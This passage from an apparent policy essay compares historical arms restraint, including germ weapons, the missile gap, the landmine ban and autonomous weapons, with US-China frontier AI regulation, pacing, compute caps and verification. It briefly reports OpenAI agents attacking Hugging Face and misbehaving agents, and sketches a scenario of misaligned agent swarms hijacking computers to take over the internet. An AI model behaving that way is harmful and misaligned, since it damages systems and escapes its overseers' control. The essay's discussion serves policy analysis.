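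The CIA essay attributes the whole dispute to missing information, which agents, intercepted messages and photographs provided only in late 1961. The CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the agencies' estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and gives more weight to the shock of Soviet advances in missiles and space. The CIA was defending its own record, but the explanation is believable because far more people knew about a satellite passing overhead than about any secret estimate.

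The US built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines armed with Polaris missiles. The false alarm explains only part of this expansion, because Kennedy's government approved much of it after learning that the US was ahead. McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Nikita Khrushchev put medium-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American advantage in long-range ones, and this brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

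American fears of a missile gap were premature and exaggerated, but defenders of the build-up can reply that a real gap would have been very dangerous and that the Soviets did arm in earnest. By October 1963 American analysts counted about 220 Soviet ICBM launchers finished or under construction, of which 105 to 120 were operational. The Soviets had begun work at all 18 sites before December 1961, so they weren't just responding to Kennedy's later orders. Around 1970 they passed the US in number of ICBMs.

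Anyone can test the AI models that Chinese companies release, so a mistake this large about them is unlikely. A secret state project would be harder to rule out, but someone who infers one from the Chinese government's general ambitions is reasoning much as the Air Force did in 1961.

### Leaving the landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention, which took effect in 1999, bars its members from using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. It has been ratified by 164 countries, according to the American Society of International Law, but the US, China, India and Israel have not joined. Russia has never signed the treaty either. It probably holds large stocks of the mines, and Ukraine accuses it of using them extensively, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland three other states to withdraw from Ottawa Convention banning antipersonnel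 mines*.

In a joint statement on 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They cited Russia's aggression and a much worse security situation since they ratified the treaty (Estonian Ministry of Defence, *Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommend withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention*, 2025). They wanted their armies to have "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). By July the three Baltic states had given formal notice of withdrawal (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025). Poland and Finland, which had joined the effort to leave, gave notice later that summer. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice.

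The withdrawals from the mine ban treaty are the clearest recent case of countries abandoning a restraint because a rival was not bound by it. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, cited an aggressive neighbour that was outside the treaty and used mines ruthlessly. But Russia had never joined the treaty, and when Estonia joined in 2004 and Finland in 2012, both knew that Russia kept its mines. They accepted this until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which made a land war on their own borders much easier to imagine. Minefields then did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023.

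Estonia would have a military reason to want mines even if Russia had signed the ban. It wants them to slow down Russian soldiers, whether or not those soldiers have mines of their own. Russia's absence makes the ban look unfair to its neighbours, but giving up mines is a military risk for them because the Russian army is so large.

Human Rights Watch objects that the withdrawals put civilians at risk for years, because mines keep killing after a war ends. The treaty also allows its members some substitutes, such as anti-tank mines and charges that a soldier sets off by hand. Norway, which has a short border with Russia in the far north, decided to stay in the treaty. A small army defending a long frontier has a reasonable case for using cheap mines, but no one can yet tell whether the mines will make an attack less likely.

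One country's departure from a weapons treaty has made it easier for others to leave. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that Lithuania had already left the separate ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, and that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament his country was considering doing the same.

### Autonomous weapons at the UN

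An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, based on what its sensors detect. Countries have discussed limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. At its 2021 review conference, most countries wanted to negotiate binding rules, but others, mainly Russia, the US, India and Israel, blocked the negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021).

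No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons pass by wide margins, but they are not binding. Russia voted against the 2023 text, which a committee of the Assembly approved by 164 votes to 5, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In 2024 only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting against that year's resolution, according to the United Nations. By the committee vote of 29 October 2026, the US and Israel had joined those three in voting against, and China abstained. Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”* gives the result as 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The US vote had changed more than US policy, since the US already opposed a binding treaty in 2021.

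The members of the weapons convention met again in Geneva in November 2026. Two months earlier, an expert group had finished three years of work with a report on what a treaty might contain. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the report and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the November text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and its delegates reportedly claimed they had no instructions allowing them to accept any negotiations. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still called on countries to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions. By half past three,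 it called on them only to "elaborate" one, and the prohibitions had been removed. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the conference set 2028 as the target for a possible accord but left open whether it would be binding.

Løvold, who works for an organisation that wants a treaty, holds both Russia and the US responsible. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian thought that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everybody could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The US also had less need to obstruct the talks, because Russia was doing it. Washington had proposed voluntary guidelines that would take five years to write, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

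In Geneva, Russia, the United States and China said little about each other's weapons. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, according to the Russian news site The Insider. The United States mentioned that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of such weapons that week. China said it was open to a protocol.

Governments make the race argument more plainly in documents they write at home. A commission set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt advised against a global ban in 2021, partly because it did not expect Russia and China to keep any promises they made. In its position paper on military AI from the same year, China asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage, a fairly clear reference to the US.

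The commission's argument was reasonable, since few people expect Russia to keep a promise that nobody can check. China's position is more ambiguous. It gives up little by being open to a ban, because it has proposed to define unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover only systems that nobody can stop once launched, which few armies want. But China abstained on a resolution that the US opposed, which makes it harder for American officials to argue that China would never discuss limits.

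Supporters of a treaty may now write one outside the convention, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. They could probably finish it quickly, because no country would have a veto. But it would not bind the strongest military powers, and the members nearest to Russia might later leave it for the reasons Estonia gave in 2025.

### Why some limits held

| Weapon | Value to the state deciding | Knowledge of the rival | Substitutes | Distance from the threat |
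|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons, US | Low | Very poor | Nuclear weapons, vaccines | An ocean |
| Long-range missiles, US | Very high | Poor until 1961 | Bombers, in part | Half an hour's flight |
| Landmines, Russia's neighbours | High | Good | Anti-tank mines, in part | A shared border |
| Autonomous weapons, major powers | High and rising | Poor | Drones with human pilots, which an enemy can jam | Varies |

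Most of the difference comes from how militarily useful the banned weapon was and whether the country had a substitute. The US kept its promise on germ weapons through twenty years of Soviet cheating because it had nuclear weapons, which were better. In the 1980s the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviets of breaking the convention, but it did not resume making germ weapons. Estonia has no nuclear weapons of its own. As a NATO member it can hope for the protection of its allies' weapons, but it evidently did not want to rely on that alone.

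Verification mattered less in the two cases where a state gave up a weapon than it did for missiles. The US held back even though it couldn't check on the Soviets, and the mine ban broke down even though everyone knew about Russia's mines. Verification mattered a great deal for missiles because the number a country needed depended on how many its rival had. Satellites calmed the panic of 1961 and later made it possible to limit missiles by treaty. Frontier AI is more like missiles in this respect, since the argument is about who is ahead and by how much.

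A country close to its rival has less time to correct a mistake about which weapons it needs. A country on Russia's border could lose territory in the time it takes to lay a minefield, so it can't wait for proof that it needs one. With AI, distance gives no country extra time, because a cyberattack crosses an ocean as quickly as a river.

### Where AI differs

When Nixon gave up biological weapons, no American industry lost its market. A ceiling on training compute would hurt companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, as well as anyone hoping the next model will bring better medicines or cheaper software. The losses would be larger, and the people who would bear them are well organised.

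AI's civilian value also makes a military ban easy to evade. Biology has the same problem. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, which let the vaccine industry carry on but also let the Soviet program Biopreparat hide weapons work behind civilian research. A treaty that forbade only dangerous uses of AI would let a cheat hide its work in an even larger civilian industry. Unlike Biopreparat, though, a company that wants customers has to show them its product, and outsiders can then see roughly how good it is.

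The Soviet Union needed thousands of scientists and a network of secret plants to break its promise. AI is easier to copy. A state that wanted to evade a limit on it could steal another country's weights or download them, so a single leak could undo the limit for everybody. But copying also makes followers depend on the leaders. An American pause on AI would slow the Chinese developers who build on the leaders' work, whereas the Soviet germ programme didn't depend on the American one and carried on after the Americans stopped. In none of the older cases did one side's restraint also hold back its rival.

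Frontier AI is also like germ weapons in that it can harm the country that makes it, a danger that missiles mostly don't pose. The people who died at Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens, and the US avoided accidents of that kind by closing its own programme, whatever the Soviets did with theirs. A rule against accidents like OpenAI's in 2026 would protect the US in the same way.

When the US gave up biological weapons in 1969, it had stronger weapons, its nuclear arsenal, to fall back on. It might not have that fallback with AI. If nuclear deterrence still works against a rival with better AI, as James Fearon expects, the US could survive being behind for a while, much as it survived without anthrax weapons. If deterrence doesn't work, the US would be closer to Estonia's position, with no stronger weapon to fall back on.

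## Safety rules designed for a world with unbound rivals

The US lost little by giving up germ weapons unilaterally, because it had better weapons to rely on. Legislators who fear China can look for AI rules that likewise do little damage at home even if no other country follows them. Ordinary testing requirements come closest, while a verified agreement is impossible unless China takes part.

### Rules that need nothing from China

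Duties to test models, report accidents or protect weights usually apply once a developer passes a threshold of compute or revenue, regardless of what China does. If Chinese developers ignore these duties, American developers who comply lose some money and perhaps a few days.

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress looked for more measures of this kind. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they want the US to prepare for AI systems doing most AI research. Each measure has to be worthwhile even if that never happens, and must not put careful laboratories or countries at a disadvantage. Their list includes giving the government a better view of automated research and building defences against disruption. They would slow research only after automated research crossed a danger threshold set in advance, and even then they would give companies incentives to move resources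 out of the riskiest research instead of stopping it. They aren't certain that slowing research would do more good than harm, but they argue that without preparation nobody will be able to try it.

Amodei has added embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a laboratory with roughly an employee's access. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Embedded evaluators can watch how a company trains its models, so they might notice agents misbehaving long before a product exists. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators whether or not its competitors did.

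Outside evaluations aren't necessarily cheap. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. That $200 million a year is eight times what Scott Alexander allowed for testing at a large company. Anthropic chose to spend it, so it presumably doesn't expect to fall behind, but a startup couldn't pay that much. The magazine concludes that rules requiring such evaluations would protect the incumbents. A revenue threshold like California's would answer much of that objection. Even with a threshold, an evaluator earning $200 million a year from one client has a reason to keep that client happy, which is an argument for letting a regulator choose the evaluator and bill the company.

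When rules like these fail, it is mostly because they achieve too little. A laboratory can report a danger accurately and still continue its work, and an American reporting law doesn't stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

Pacing goes further, because it is meant to slow development. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of the next generation of AI, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

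His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side complies.

Training would continue under this plan, but companies would take longer to make each model safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, so the second step needs government help. Amodei would prefer a law that covers every American frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule did, which supports Amodei's preference.

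By November, Amodei had outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and pacing. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires, so setting a good example does not justify a company's decision to race.

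The size of the American lead limits how much the plan can slow development. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that nobody is slowing "will pull ahead". This limit allows a delay of six months to a year, depending on how much Chinese developers gain from following close behind American ones.

Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American advantage in compute matters more than a lead in months, because AIs that do research run on compute. Parrack puts that advantage at nine to one. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the US used up some of its lead on safety, it could then match China's research speed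 with a fraction of its own chips, or research faster than China and rebuild the lead.

Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these problems, but this evidence comes from one company in one year, and nobody knows which setbacks would have been avoided. The compute argument also depends on export controls holding, and Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its chips while American companies, which compete with one another, could not.

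### How large a lead is enough?

On a trip to Washington, Qian kept hearing that the US would be more comfortable with pacing if stricter export controls put it further ahead. Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. American policy seems to imply that a larger lead is always better, and Amodei wants the lead "as large as possible". In that case, no lead is ever large enough for the US to slow down. Qian warns that "get ahead first" would become a "permanent cudgel" against any attempt to regulate the speed of development.

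Qian thinks the obstacle is largely psychological. Someone who knows that Chinese models are months behind may still fear that China has a secret advantage or is better at putting AI to commercial use. A longer lead at the frontier does not ease either fear.

In Amodei's defence, the lead is hard to measure, and a government that could be wrong by several months is right to keep a reserve. But it should decide how large that reserve needs to be. If Congress decided that the US needed to stay three months ahead, a lead of 6.5 months would leave 3.5 months for safety work, and a lead of 12 months would leave nine. Without a figure, none of the extra months go to safety. Any figure could be wrong, especially if AI begins to do most of the research and each month of lead matters far more than it does now, but a legislator who wanted to raise it would at least have to explain why.

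### Pairing rules with export controls

Amodei wants to widen America's AI lead over China, while accepting that safety rules will reduce it. If China doesn't follow the rules, his proposed controls on chips, distillation and theft are supposed to make up for the delay. But these controls cost American companies sales and invite retaliation, and they fail when Chinese companies find other sources, as Moonshot did when it turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models.

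Chinese state media have noticed the combination. The Global Times described pacing as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In the same newspaper, Qi argued that Americans who want to slow down and those who reject a moratorium are not really in conflict, because both want to contain China. The charge is propaganda from a government with its own AI industry to promote, but it has some basis. Under Amodei's plan, the US would slow down only as far as it can without China catching up, and would work to delay that point, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask what China gains from the plan.

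Whether a wider US lead makes a later agreement harder depends partly on whether the US would ever trade that lead away. Fist and colleagues want a longer lead in part because it would give American negotiators more leverage. Leverage works when the other side can get relief by agreeing, but Amodei proposes to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China would then be accepting limits on its AI without any easing of the limits on its chips. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and the grimmest answer, from Katzke and Futerman, is a pre-emptive attack.

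Export controls have not stopped the US and China from talking so far. The US tightened its chip rules on 16 November 2026, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the newspaper that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". That suggests the controls give the US bargaining power. This leverage may not last, since Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may legally buy while it develops its own.

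### Rules that respond to a rival

A reciprocal rule tightens when a rival shows restraint and loosens or lapses when it doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI already make some of their safety promises depend on competitors' behavior in this way. A law could do the same, with public criteria and someone independent to apply them.

One such rule, suggested by Parrack, could hold US research compute at, say, twice China's. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the US has nine. If China uses half a unit for research, American laboratories may use one, or 11 per cent of their total. If China uses its whole unit for research, they may use two, or 22 per cent. The rest would go to safety work and to customers. On the Federal Reserve's much lower estimate of the American advantage, 5.3 to one, the maximum would be 38 per cent.

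Such a cap does the US little harm if China refuses to slow down, because the cap rises with Chinese effort. It also gives China a way to slow American development by slowing its own, which no other American policy does. But China would have to accept permanent second place, and it may refuse. American compute may also be split among several laboratories. If the US had two units of compute to China's one, four American laboratories sharing them equally would have half a unit each, less than a single Chinese project that combined all of China's chips.

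Under a cruder version, an American speed limit would lapse once Chinese models came within, say, three months of the frontier. The measured gap rises and falls with every release, so the test would need an average over a year or so. American companies that disliked the limit would have an incentive to exaggerate Chinese progress, and officials might believe them, just as some officials in the late 1950s wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

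A sensible reciprocal law would suspend limits on the speed of AI development if China didn't adopt similar ones. It would keep the duties to test and confine models whatever China does, because accidents at home become more likely if American laboratories speed up.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement doesn't take effect until the other side signs it, so if a rival refuses, the US loses only the time spent negotiating. The danger is that a rival signs, cheats, and gains ground on the US before anyone notices.

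*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Amodei describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the American-Soviet missile treaties. The article objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether the AI inside is training its own successor or answering routine questions. The nuclear powers faced a similar problem in 1963, when they banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which they could not detect from a distance.

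Chips and buildings are the easiest things to check. An Nvidia H100 chip manages roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, needs

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

working for 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds. With cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts. Satellites can find a site of that size, and inspectors could compare the number of chips inside with sales records.

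A cheat could spread the chips over ten sites that look like ordinary commercial data centres, though this makes training harder. It could also use fewer chips and train for longer, since 8,000 chips would finish the same run in a year. A treaty that slows a cheat that much still achieves some of its purpose. Smuggled and domestically made chips are harder to track because they have no foreign sales record.

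Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. Inspectors would need access to the machines or their logs, and might learn the methods that give a laboratory its lead. Better methods can also produce a more capable model from a permitted amount of compute, and a stolen model needs no training run. Fist and colleagues therefore want the government to speed up work on verification technology for countries that don't trust each other. Embedded evaluators could do some of the checking in America, but China would have little reason to trust evaluators hired by American companies.

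### When both sides would choose a moratorium

Even if verification worked, both governments would still have to want the agreement. Roussel and colleagues work out when a moratorium on superintelligence serves each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. Pausing removes that danger but lowers the state's chance of finishing first.

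A safe victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, coming second is worth 0, and a loss of control is worth −C to both states. When C is 2, a loss of control is twice as far below coming second as a safe victory is above it.

If two equally capable states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent by racing. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) on average and pausing is worth 0.5, so pausing is better when C is above about 1.6. The table also applies the paper's formulas to unequal states. Its first column gives the leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

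| Leader's chance | Both race | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Self-interested states can therefore agree to a moratorium, but only if both regard a loss of control as considerably worse than defeat and, over a wide range of C, also trust each other. An agreement is easier to reach when winning matters less. If coming second is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold for two equal states falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty has almost the same effect. Bessent put the value of winning at its maximum, as The New Indian Express points out, when he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.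 That leaves the least room for an agreement.

The formulas also imply that widening the lead has mixed effects. As the leader's chance of winning rises from 50 to 88 per cent, the value of C needed for it to pause alone falls from 8.9 to 1.4. But the value needed for the follower to join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6, because by then cutting corners is its only real hope of winning. Export controls could therefore make the United States more willing to hold back but China less so.

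The New Indian Express sees Amodei's plan as a case where the leader holds back and the follower keeps racing. It argues that greater Chinese fear of losing control would end this situation, but a shortage of chips would not. The newspaper is right about the follower's choice, but a shortage of chips would still protect the leader. A state with an 88 per cent chance of winning an equal contest has only a 62 per cent chance if it pauses alone. Raising the first figure to 95 per cent raises the second to 82.

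The model comes from a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that states choose only once, with no option of slowing down, so it can't be used to test pacing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a lack of verification could make a moratorium unworkable even if both sides wanted one.

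They argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mostly Western and includes Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. They give almost no evidence of what China's leaders believe, even though the follower's view of C determines whether it would join a moratorium.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

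When Trump received Xi in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue. It was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Bessent, who had prepared it with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, said on 10 November that work had begun "by establishing a new dialogue", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

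He expected the two sides to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents and to compare how they test advanced models before release. The meeting of the two presidents in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the channel nor the comparison limits what anyone may build, so neither depends much on trust. Sharing test methods could still matter, because it would show Chinese regulators, who have concentrated on political content, how others test for more dangerous abilities.

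Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should start without a person, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The promise does not cover smaller operations, and satellites cannot be used to check whether a person approved an attack.

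It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The presidents discussed AI, which may be what the White House had in mind, but the reports from Shenzhen describe no separate meeting of officials under the dialogue. The Board of Trade, which the two governments also created in 2026, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

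Trump's position is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But Interfax-Ukraine reported that in his speech to the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that might restrain the technology. A warning channel is compatible with both statements, but a verified limit on training would be hard to reconcile with the second. He and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.
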